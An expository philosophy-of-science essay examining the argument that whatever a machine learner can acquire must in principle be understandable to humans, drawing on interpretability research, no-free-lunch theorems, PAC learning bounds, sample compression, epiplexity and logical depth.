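# Must Anything a Learner Can Acquire Be Understandable to Humans in Principle?

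## The argument and its terms

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a system acquires an ability from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Such systems play Go, predict the shapes of proteins and hold conversations, and often nobody can explain how they do it. According to one argument, this ignorance need not be permanent, because a system can learn only where there is some regularity to learn, and people could come to understand any regularity given enough time and help. If the argument is sound, nothing a machine learns is permanently beyond human understanding.

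In numbered form it is short:

1. A learner generalises only if its target is regular.
2. Whatever is regular has a description shorter than a list of all its cases.
3. Humans can in principle understand any such description.
4. Therefore humans can in principle understand anything a learner can acquire.

A learner is any system, living or machine, that improves at a task from examples or experience. A child learning to tell dogs from cats and a spam filter are both learners. The target is the function or pattern in the world that the learner has to match, such as the difference between dogs and cats. Generalisation is success on cases the learner did not train on. A pupil who memorises last year's exam answers and fails this year's exam has not generalised. A regularity is a pattern that lets someone describe data more briefly than by listing every item. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations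 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of an idealised pendulum. A table of its positions could go on forever, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce the whole table.

Premise 1 is the first step of the argument, and learning theory has formal results that bear on it. Premises 2 and 3 together make the second step, from regularity to human understanding. Premise 2 follows more or less automatically from the definition of regularity. Premise 3 does not, because a description can be shorter than a list and still be enormous. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare tic-tac-toe and Go. Both games are regular enough for machines to learn. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, and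 any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play.

### Networks, weights and training

Most of the disputed cases concern neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It consists of many small units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The network's architecture is the number of units, how they connect and which fixed function they use. The architecture defines a family of networks, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out, and the weights specify one member.

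People choose a network's architecture but not its individual weights, which training sets. In supervised training, a common form, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error in the network's answers, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The mechanism is the computation the trained network performs to produce its answers.

Lillicrap and Kording observed in 2019 that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. The trained network, however, has millions of weights. Its makers can read every weight and run any experiment they like, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the processing works. Researchers have since worked out how some small networks operate, but Ayonrinde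 and Jaburi wrote in 2025 that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task.

### What there is to understand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. A person might understand any of three things about this case. The target is the relation between a patient's condition and the chance of dying. The mechanism is the calculation that turns a patient's record into a risk score. The training process is the procedure that fitted the model to past records.

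Someone can understand one of these without the others, as Lillicrap and Kording's programmers understand the training process but not the mechanism. Philosophers of science still disagree about whether a person can use a network to understand a target while the network's mechanism stays obscure. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, tries to settle the dispute by asking under which conditions deep networks give people explanatory understanding of real phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A neural network can be either, as a map can. People normally use a map of Midtown Manhattan as a vehicle for understanding the streets, but the map becomes the object if they study its colours and lettering.

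Writers do not always distinguish these. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the training algorithm. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts his classification but applies the same phrase to the mathematical path from input to output, which is the mechanism.

The slip matters for the numbered argument because its first premise is about targets, while its conclusion about "anything a learner can acquire" seems to cover mechanisms too. That does not follow, since a learner might match a simple target through a hopelessly complicated computation. To cover mechanisms, the argument needs the further premise that a learner which has captured a regular target has done so by a computation with a manageable description.

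### Four grades of understanding

"Understand" is no more precise than "it". In the weakest sense, a person understands a model if they can predict its output. A nurse who has watched the pneumonia model score several hundred patients may predict the next score quite well without knowing how the model produces it.

A more demanding grade is following each step. In Lipton's version, a person takes the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, works through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Someone could do this and grasp very little. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which an English speaker answers Chinese messages by following a gigantic rule-book. Searle concludes that this person does not understand Chinese. A common reply is that the person and the room together do.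 On either view, the person carries out every step without knowing what the messages are about.

One can also state the rule, in words or symbols much shorter than the steps. For one part of the pneumonia model, the rule is "asthma lowers the risk". A stated rule can be wrong, and the error is hard to spot when the rule describes a mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

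The highest grade of understanding is being able to say why the rule works. Asthma did go with fewer deaths in the records, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who knows only the rule might use the model to decide who needs care, and would then withhold treatment from the patients it had been saving. Knowing why the rule held would let the doctor foresee that it would fail when used this way. This grade is closest to what philosophers usually mean by "understanding". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person can know that it is raining by looking, without knowing why. Understanding requires a grasp of causes, or more broadly of how one thing depends on another. A feeling of insight does not count as evidence of understanding, since people also have that feeling about bad explanations.

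The grades are not strictly ordered, since a programmer can say what a sorting program does and prove that it works without tracing it through a million entries. But premise 3 means something different at each grade, so establishing it for following the steps does not establish it for saying why the rule works.

### Two readings of "in principle"

On a weak reading, people can understand something in principle if it is logically possible for them to do so with unlimited time, paper and patience. On this reading, it is nearly trivial that people can follow the mechanism of any neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, a full trace of the computation on a given input, which amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. They add that such traces are typically not very concise or illuminating. *How Causal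 Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly warns that not every true claim that a network matches an algorithm will explain much. It discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that can be read as a recipe for matching a network to any suitable algorithm, always available in principle though perhaps not feasible in practice.

On a strong reading, an actual human being, with a human memory and lifespan, and with teachers, notes and tools, must be able to eventually grasp the matter. The description then has to be surveyable, meaning small enough or well enough organised for one person to follow as a whole. Lipton concedes that his "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. Simple arithmetic supports his argument. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, eight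 hours a day, would need about a year for a million of them and nearly a thousand years for a billion.

Tools make the strong reading harder to pin down. A person may plainly use a pencil, but it is less clear whether they may use another machine that studies the network and reports back. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The experimenters gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image-processing networks as plain text, with no means of running them. The model recovered some structure, but several claims it based on partial tracing failed when the experimenters checked them. Even if such reports became perfectly reliable, a person who accepted one would have an isolated piece of knowledge about what the network does, like the knowledge that it is raining. That knowledge would become understanding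 only if the report connected the parts in a way the person could follow.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the two readings. Premise 3 is easy to grant on the weak reading, but the conclusion is then of little use to anyone who wants to know how a system works. The conclusion would be remarkable on the strong reading, but premise 3 then needs a defence.

### Explanatory Optimism

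The clearest recent statement of the optimistic position is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, published it in 2025 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Their paper is about mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for causal explanations of what happens inside neural networks, and they regard the principle as a conjecture on which the field depends.

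The strong form of the claim is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. This distinction is separate from the one between weak and strong readings of "in principle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people sufficient time, good and concise explanations, memory devices and cognitive tools.

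They also suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network and should not depend on the number of input examples. This rules out a plain list of weights and a table of answers, but still allows explanations of very different lengths. For a network with a trillion parameters, an explanation whose length in bits was the square root of that number would run to some twenty thousand words. One whose length was the number divided by its logarithm would fill several thousand books. Both lengths satisfy the condition, but only the first is plausibly surveyable.

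Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper contains most of the parts of the numbered argument, but they do not derive the principle from it. They tie generalisation to structure in the data, identify structure with compressibility, and link understanding to compression. But a zip file is a compressed version of a document, and it is not obvious that having one helps anyone understand the document. On their account, explanations are compressions that help people understand. A short description is therefore not enough for understanding, which rules out any quick proof of premise 3.

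The principle depends heavily on the term "explanatory complexity class", which they leave undefined. The idea is modeled on computing, where any universal machine can simulate any other. By analogy, and following the physicist David Deutsch, intelligences of one class would be able to explain each other. They leave to future work what such a class looks like and how anyone would prove that two intelligences belong to the same one. Until someone supplies a definition, the principle is very hard to refute, because a defender could always reply that a network that resisted all explanation belonged to a different class.

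They say that they provide "no arguments for the truth" of the principle. They argue instead that interpretability research needs at least the weak form, and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to consider changing direction. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it is not evidence that the principle is true.

### Alien concepts

The same paper describes what would make the principle false. Let *C*<sub>M</sub> be the set of concepts a machine understands and *C*<sub>H</sub> the set that humans understand. If *C*<sub>M</sub> lies wholly inside *C*<sub>H</sub>, people already have every concept they need. Otherwise, the remainder *C*<sub>M</sub> \ *C*<sub>H</sub> contains the machine concepts that people lack. People could acquire some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation. They could not acquire the others, called alien concepts,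 because no effective translation into human terms exists. These form the set *C*<sub>A</sub>. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture permits a large remainder but requires that few or no alien concepts be vital to the machine's behaviour.

Teaching a machine's concept to one person proves that the concept is not alien, but failing to teach it proves very little, because a better teacher or a better explanation might later succeed.

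The proposed counterexamples to the argument come in three kinds. Some things may be regular but so large that even the best account of them is more than a person can survey. Some mechanisms may consist of simple steps that a person can inspect, yet lack any organisation that would let a person say why they work. And some learners may rely on alien concepts, or on patterns that human senses do not pick out.

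## Why learning requires regularity

The argument's first premise is that a learner generalises only if its target is regular. One way to test this is to remove all regularity from the target and see how well a learner can still do.

### Learning without regularity

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example about breakfast. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which can take two values. That makes eight possible kinds of bowl. Suppose a learner has the right labels for six kinds and has to guess the other two, A and B. If nothing ties the labels of different bowls together, A and B can have any of four combinations of labels. A learner that guesses "not tasty" for A and "tasty" for B does as follows:

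| True label of A | True label of B | Wrong guesses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | tasty | 0 | 0 |
| not tasty | not tasty | 1 | ½ |
| tasty | tasty | 1 | ½ |
| tasty | not tasty | 2 | 1 |

The average error is one half. A different pair of guesses would produce the same four errors in a different order. The six known labels do not help, because the same four possibilities remain for A and B whatever those labels are. So every learner gets half of the unseen bowls wrong on average over all 256 ways of labelling the eight bowls, including a learner that ignores its data and one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds.

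In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the next bowl is a fifty-fifty guess however many bowls one has already tasted, and so that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject his conclusion because, they argue, he has not justified assuming this about the actual world.

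Their objection does not undermine premise 1, which needs only the conditional claim that no learner does better than guessing if the known cases carry no information about the new ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes this a matter of degree, with a formula in which how well a learner generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the targets that actually occur.

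A gap remains between the theorems and premise 1, because the theorems are about averages over many targets and premise 1 is about a single target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement than Wolpert's. They argue that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. The other learner can have the right labelling built in and always output it. They conclude that every learner that works from data alone needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some labellings over others.

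A learner that always gives the same answers has not learned anything, but one that uses examples to choose between two fixed sets of answers has. Suppose two tables each contain a million labels chosen by coin flips, and both are built into a learner whose target is one of them. Seven random examples are enough to identify the right table with a probability above 99 per cent, and the learner then predicts all the remaining labels correctly. Its target almost certainly has no short description unless the description can refer to the tables. Premise 1 is therefore false if "regular" simply means having a short description. It can be true only if the description may draw on whatever the learner started with.

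### How many examples a rule needs

Beating a guess is a low standard. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced a more exact one, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Valiant was interested in skills that people acquire without explicit instructions, such as recognising a table. He noted that people find it hard to say what procedure they use, so a learned skill can be obscure even to the person who has it.

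Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern definition of PAC learning. An unknown target function *f* labels every possible input 0 or 1. The learner is given a class of functions that contains *f*. It receives labeled inputs drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution and outputs a hypothesis *h*. The error of *h* is the probability that *h* and *f* disagree on a new input from that distribution. For every target in the class and every distribution, a PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with error at most ε. The definition allows some error because rare inputs may never appear among the examples, and some chance of failure because the examples may be unrepresentative. Servedio restricts the targets to a class partly because there would be nothing to learn if a fresh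 coin toss decided every label, which is also the reason behind premise 1.

A short calculation shows how many examples are enough when the learner chooses from a finite set *H* of rules that contains the target. Suppose that it picks any rule that fits all *m* of its examples. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule gives the right label for one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. Since *H* contains |*H*| rules, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most |*H*|*e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. This is no greater than δ as long as

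*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

The calculation applies to complicated rules as well as simple ones, because it depends only on the number of possible rules. Descriptions of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> rules. As Servedio observes, the number of examples needed is proportional to the length of the description that picks out one rule. With ε = 0.05, each extra bit requires about 14 more examples.

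Suppose every input consists of 20 yes-or-no properties, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. The learner must have an error of at most 5 per cent with a probability of at least 99 per cent, so ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If 100 bits are enough to write any rule in the class, then ln|*H*| is about 69.3, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and the bound is about 1,480 examples, or roughly one in seven hundred of the possible inputs.

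If the class contains every possible function of the 20 properties, picking out one of them takes a list of 1,048,576 labels, one for each input. The bound then rises to about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of inputs. That number is sufficient, and the learner might need fewer, but it still needs a great many if coin flips decided the labels and all inputs are equally likely. It can memorise the labels it has seen but cannot generalise from them, so it gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong. To reach an error of 5 per cent, it must have seen 90 per cent of all inputs, which takes about 2.4 million random draws.

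Learnable rules can also be very long. A billion-bit rule is no use with 20 properties, because the full list of labels is a thousand times shorter. But 40 yes-or-no properties give about 1.1 trillion inputs, so a billion-bit rule is about a thousandth as long as the list. The bound is then about 14 billion examples, little more than 1 per cent of the inputs. A learner with that many examples can therefore generalise to the other 99 per cent, using a rule that would fill about two hundred books if written out in English.

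This is important for premise 3. Learnability limits the length of a description only relative to the amount of data, so a rule that a machine has learned may still be too long for a person to read, remember or survey.

### From learning back to compression

The PAC calculation derives generalisation from short rules. Premise 1 is the converse, that wherever there is generalisation, there is a short description. The example with 20 properties shows why this is nearly right. Suppose a learner has used 1,480 examples to reach an error of 5 per cent over all the inputs. Anyone with the learning program and the same examples can repeat the training and recover a prediction for every input. Each example takes 21 bits, one for each property and one for the label, so the examples take about 31,000 bits. Recording where the predictions are wrong takes about 300,000 more with an efficient code. The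 complete table of a million labels can therefore be described in about a third of its original size, plus the length of the learning program.

That last item also covers the learner with two random tables built in, which saves nothing because its program is more than two million bits long.

Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a general result of this kind in 1990. They defined compression as finding a written rule that fits every example in a sample and whose length in bits grows more slowly than the number of examples. They showed that any class of functions with an efficient PAC learner also has an efficient procedure for finding such rules, provided that adding a list of exceptions to a rule in the class always gives another rule in the class. The procedure uses the learner to get a rule that is right about nearly all of the sample, then adds the few cases where it is wrong as exceptions.

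Another line of research measures compression in examples instead of bits. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth began it in 1986 and called it sample compression. Cai, Gupta and colleagues explain the idea in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) with points on a plane. An unknown upright rectangle contains all the positive points and none of the negative ones. From a sample of any size, a learner can keep only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points. The smallest upright rectangle around these four contains every positive point in the sample and no negative one, so four examples are enough to recover all the sample's labels.

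Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any class of functions with a compression scheme of bounded size is PAC learnable, and they asked whether the converse holds. About thirty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) proved that it does in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Leaving computing time aside, a class is PAC learnable exactly when this number is finite. Moran and Yehudayoff showed that a class of VC dimension *d* always has a compression scheme whose size does not depend on the size of the sample, although it may grow exponentially with *d*. Cai and colleagues reduced the exponential to roughly *d*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *d*, in a proof they credit to a system of AI agents working autonomously. For *d* = 20, ignoring constants, this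 reduces the size from about a million examples to about 7,500.

Counting bits is different from counting examples. No fixed number of bits can specify every rule of the form "every number from *t* upwards is positive", because *t* can have infinitely many digits. Yet keeping one example, the smallest number labelled positive in the sample, is enough to recover all the sample's labels. A kept example might also be a photograph that takes millions of bits to store, and the theory still counts it as one example.

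Sample compression also gives little support to the idea that what is learnable must be intelligible. Four points seem to explain the rectangle because everyone knows how to draw a box around them. But in Moran and Yehudayoff's general construction, the reconstructed rule is a majority vote among many hypotheses, each produced by running a learner on a small group of the kept examples. Cai and colleagues add that their bounds concern the size of the compressed sample, not the work of finding it or reconstructing the rule.

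### Regular targets that learners cannot find

Under Premise 1, learning requires regularity, but regularity is not sufficient. A learner with enough examples must still find a rule that fits them, and Servedio points out that this is often computationally hard.

Valiant took his example from cryptography. Suppose a cipher is quick to compute with the key, but an attacker without the key cannot work out even an approximation to it after choosing many messages and seeing their encryptions. The cipher is then a function that is easy to compute but impossible to learn in any reasonable time. The standard modern form of this idea is the pseudorandom function. A short secret key fixes all its outputs, but no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish it from a function whose outputs come from coin flips.

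A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key can label each of the 1.1 trillion inputs from the earlier example. The resulting table is extremely regular, since the key and a short program reproduce all of it. The PAC bound is also only about 1,870 examples, and almost any key that fits that many will predict the rest well. But there are 2<sup>128</sup> keys to search, which would take a computer about ten billion billion years at a trillion keys per second.

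A cleverer learner could not avoid the search if pseudorandom functions exist. Suppose one could predict new labels of a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance. On a truly random function, every learner is right only half the time, as in the oatmeal example. One could therefore tell the two kinds of function apart by running the learner and checking its score, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography rests on related assumptions, and Valiant already cited a result showing that general circuits are unlearnable if factoring large integers is hard.

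Designers publish their ciphers, and a student with the key and enough patience can compute an output by hand and state the rule behind it. So people can understand some regularities when someone explains them, even though no practical learner can acquire them from examples. Valiant concluded that if only fairly simple concepts are learnable from examples, a good teacher of complicated ones has to identify the intermediate concepts, name them and put them in order.

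More ordinary rules can also be easy or hard to learn depending on the circumstances, even when the rule is equally short. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain positions in a string of bits is odd, and the learner has to find out which positions count. Servedio explains that this is easy with correct labels, since each example is a linear equation and a computer can solve the equations together. But when random errors flip some of the labels, no efficient method is known, and most researchers believe that none exists. Memory also matters. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the string's length needs exponentially many examples.

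### Structure for a limited observer

The usual measure of how briefly one can describe something is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run and whether anyone could find it. A million pseudorandom bits generated from a 128-bit key are therefore very simple by this measure, although every practical learner has to treat them as noise.

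Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January, propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Let *X* be some random data and *T* a limit on running time. Consider every program *P* that stays within the limit and assigns a probability *P*(*X*) to each possible form of the data. The score of a program is

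|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Good predictions make that term small. Let *P*\* be the program with the lowest total. Its length, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The bits that remain are the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

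A string of *n* coin flips has almost no epiplexity and *n* bits of entropy, because the best program just treats all strings as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly *n* bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. An observer with unlimited time would find only as much information as the key contains.

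Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets the new state of each cell from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits specify any of them. The models' task was to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, they soon predicted as well as possible and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the output was effectively noise to them. With rule 54, they improved steadily as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules have equally short descriptions but differ greatly in how much structure a limited learner can extract from them.

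A further experiment with rule 54 bears on the extra premise about mechanisms, that a learner which has captured a regular target does so by a manageable computation. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predict the final row directly with models that work through the intermediate rows. When computing power was scarce, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose with more computing, probably because they were learning about patterns that move along the row and what happens when these collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because these models had found the short rule and were applying it. If that interpretation is right, the direct models lacked the computing power to run the rule that produced the data and learned a description longer than the rule instead, which counts against the extra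 premise.

Even the order of the data can change how much structure a learner extracts. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves and then the final position, or the final position and then the moves. Both versions contain the same information, but the one that began with the position was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were later better at judging which side had the advantage.

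The measurements are rough. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use trained networks instead and estimate program length from the course of training. Their simpler method adds up how far the prediction error is above its final value throughout training. They acknowledge that this method is not rigorous, and its estimates are typically several times larger than those of their more careful method, though the two mostly rank datasets similarly. They prove only that, for some data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow, so the evidence for richer structure comes from the experiments.

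Whether a pattern counts as regular depends on what the observer already knows and how much time and memory they have. This creates a problem for the step from premise 1 to premise 3. Premise 1 is defensible if "regular" means regular for a particular learner, given its built-in assumptions and computing resources. But premise 3 is about people, whose limits are different. A pattern that a machine extracts from billions of examples may look like noise to a person who sees the same data, and it takes a further argument to show that teaching and tools could always enable people to understand such patterns.

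A short description of the data may exist but be too hard for any learner to use. Finzi and colleagues consider the possibility that much simpler programs could account for natural data such as text and images, for instance by simulating the basic laws of physics from which everything else arises. They think this would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. If so, anything that people or machines learned about the data would have to take a longer form.

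## Whether regularity makes knowledge understandable

According to premise 3, humans can in principle understand whatever has a description shorter than a list. The most direct argument for this is that understanding something is just having a short description of it.

### Comprehension as compression

In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz imagined someone scattering points on a page at random. He claimed that a single formula could always generate a line through all the points in the order the person drew them. If every formula counted as a law, nothing could be lawless, and calling the world lawful would be uninformative. Leibniz observed that when a rule is very complex, people see what fits it as irregular. He thought God had chosen the order with the simplest rules and the richest phenomena.

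A polynomial of degree nine can pass through any ten points at different horizontal positions. But it has ten coefficients, so stating the formula takes as many numbers as listing the heights of the points. If the ten points lie on a straight line, two numbers replace the ten heights and also predict the height of an eleventh point on the line.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin built a general theory on this contrast. He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates observations, and like Kolmogorov he measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. He argues that "comprehension is compression", meaning that we understand by explaining many facts with few assumptions. In *The Limits of Reason* (Scientific American, 2006), he credits Leibniz with the idea that a theory must be simpler than the data it explains.

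A short description can be hard to understand, as the zip file shows. This is a problem for Chaitin's thesis, which would otherwise establish premise 3 almost at once, because everything regular has a short description. A compression program replaces repetition in a document with something shorter, so the better it works, the less pattern it leaves for a reader to recognise. A perfectly compressed encyclopaedia would look like a record of coin flips. The physicist Charles Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, points out that the shortest program for anything is itself almost incompressible, since otherwise a still shorter program would do the same job.

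The extreme case is omega, a number Chaitin defined as the probability that a computer program eventually stops if coin flips supply its bits. Its first thousand binary digits encode whether each program up to a thousand bits long ever stops. A table of those answers would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. To extract the answers from the digits, one runs all programs side by side and adds up the probabilities of those that stop. Once the sum reaches the known digits, any program of up to a thousand bits that is still running will run forever. But no computer could finish this procedure in any realistic time, and Bennett notes that the digits are algorithmically random. Someone who memorised the digits would have an enormous amount of mathematics in compressed form without understanding any of it.

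In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld avoids this result by counting only the compressions that people can use. He holds that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof so he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the outline and a few methods and can reconstruct the rest. Wilkenfeld grants that one could also shorten the proof by noticing runs of similar symbols, and that this would not help anyone understand it.

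Wilkenfeld's account of understanding is more plausible than Chaitin's, but it does not support premise 3. The question was whether people can use the short description of any regular thing, and Wilkenfeld excludes the descriptions they cannot use. He argues that a representation too complicated for a person's mind cannot be what anyone means by that person's understanding. For some regular things, every representation small enough for a human mind may still generate very little of the information people want.

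The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* draws a pessimistic conclusion from Chaitin's ideas. If the point of science is to produce concise descriptions, and a human being contains only a finite amount of information, there seem to be strong limits on what science can achieve. The reviewer thinks Chaitin is too restrictive about acceptable descriptions because he adopted a measure of complexity that Kolmogorov designed for describing randomness. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas describe it usefully without giving the position of any molecule. The apparent limit therefore does not prove that science must fail, but avoiding it depends on finding a description that leaves out the right details.

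### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

Even a short description in plain English may leave the reader with nearly all the work of finding what it describes. Bennett mentions a puzzle, made famous by the computer scientist William Gasarch, about colouring the squares of a 17 by 17 grid with four colours so that no upright rectangle has four corners of the same colour. If each colouring is written as a row of letters, one per square, then "the first valid colouring in alphabetical order" describes exactly one grid. The phrase is easy to understand, but it gives almost no idea of what the grid looks like, and there are about 10<sup>174</sup> ways to colour the squares. Researchers found a valid colouring only in 2012. Checking one is easy by comparison, since there are only 18,496 rectangles.

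Bennett uses the term "logical depth" for the amount of computation needed to produce a thing from its short description. *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization* informally defines it as the number of steps on the deductive or causal path from a thing's plausible origin to the thing itself. Formally, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be.

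Writing out the grid's colours takes 578 bits, two for each square. Suppose that a 200-bit program can search for the first valid colouring. A program that just prints the finished grid is much faster, but it is about 378 bits longer than necessary because it contains the whole grid. If every other fast program has at least as many unnecessary bits, the grid is deep, with a significance of about 378 bits. A string of coin flips is shallow because a program that prints it is fast and has no unnecessary bits. A string of zeros is shallow too, because its shortest program is also fast.

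Bennett proposed this measure because he thought organised things in nature, such as a DNA molecule, contain evidence of a long history. It also separates some of the grades of understanding. A person who knows the phrase about the grid can state the rule and explain why it allows only one colouring, but cannot predict the colour of a square near the middle. With a deep object, someone may understand the rule fully yet have no grasp of what follows from it.

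Trained neural networks have a similar gap between a short description and its result. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the compact description of a network is its training recipe. Someone who knows the recipe can vary it and predict some of the effects, or use it on a new problem. But the recipe does not explain how the finished network tells a cat from a dog. Most of the information in the weights comes from the training data, which are not short. Lillicrap and Kording remark that a person who had all the images and labels read out to them would still not meaningfully understand them as a whole. Even with the data, the only known general way to get the weights from the recipe is to carry out the training. The weights may therefore be logically deep relative to the data, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

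Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a short description of the trained network itself exists. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. Such facts do not follow from any principle, and a system that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store many of these facts. The techniques available in 2019 could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken networks were no easier for people to understand. Temperature summarises a gas well because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas brain cells may each be different and carry traces of a whole lifetime.

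These are reasons for doubt, not proof. The figure of 100,000 shows how far certain techniques could go without losing performance, and a better technique might go further. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may still find an intermediate language for describing how trained networks work.

### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. His argument is modelled on the universal computer and does not depend on the length of descriptions. A machine with a small set of basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, so adding operations makes it faster but does not let it compute anything more. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations has a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it. Any other intelligence could then surpass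 people only in speed and memory, which people can supplement with computers. He considers the idea of something people could never understand, even with such help, equivalent to belief in the supernatural.

The history of science gives this claim some support. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people later worked out quantum mechanics, which has little to do with hunting or gathering. This would be surprising if evolution had equipped people to think about only a fixed list of topics.

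But the analogy with computers proves less than Deutsch needs. Alan Turing based his definition of computation on a person who follows rules mechanically, and Valiant (2013), in *Probably Approximately Correct*, notes that this left out intuition and creativity. Universality guarantees only that a person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, as the man in Searle's Chinese Room does without knowing what the messages are about.

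A defender of Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a kind of computation. On this view, an alien understands something by running a program in its brain, and a human brain with enough extra memory could run the same program. The person would then be thinking the alien's thoughts instead of following instructions about them. However, people acquire new ways of thinking by learning, not by loading programs into their brains, and the theory of universal computers does not show that people can learn every program a brain could run. If engineers rebuilt a brain to run the program directly, it would also be unclear whether the human had understood anything or had been replaced by an alien mind.

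Computers do not obviously give people this understanding either. Wilkenfeld discusses scientists who cannot do their calculations unaided. They still understand a great deal if they know what kind of result to expect, or can remember the results and reason with them. But someone who knows only which button starts a prediction program understands very little.

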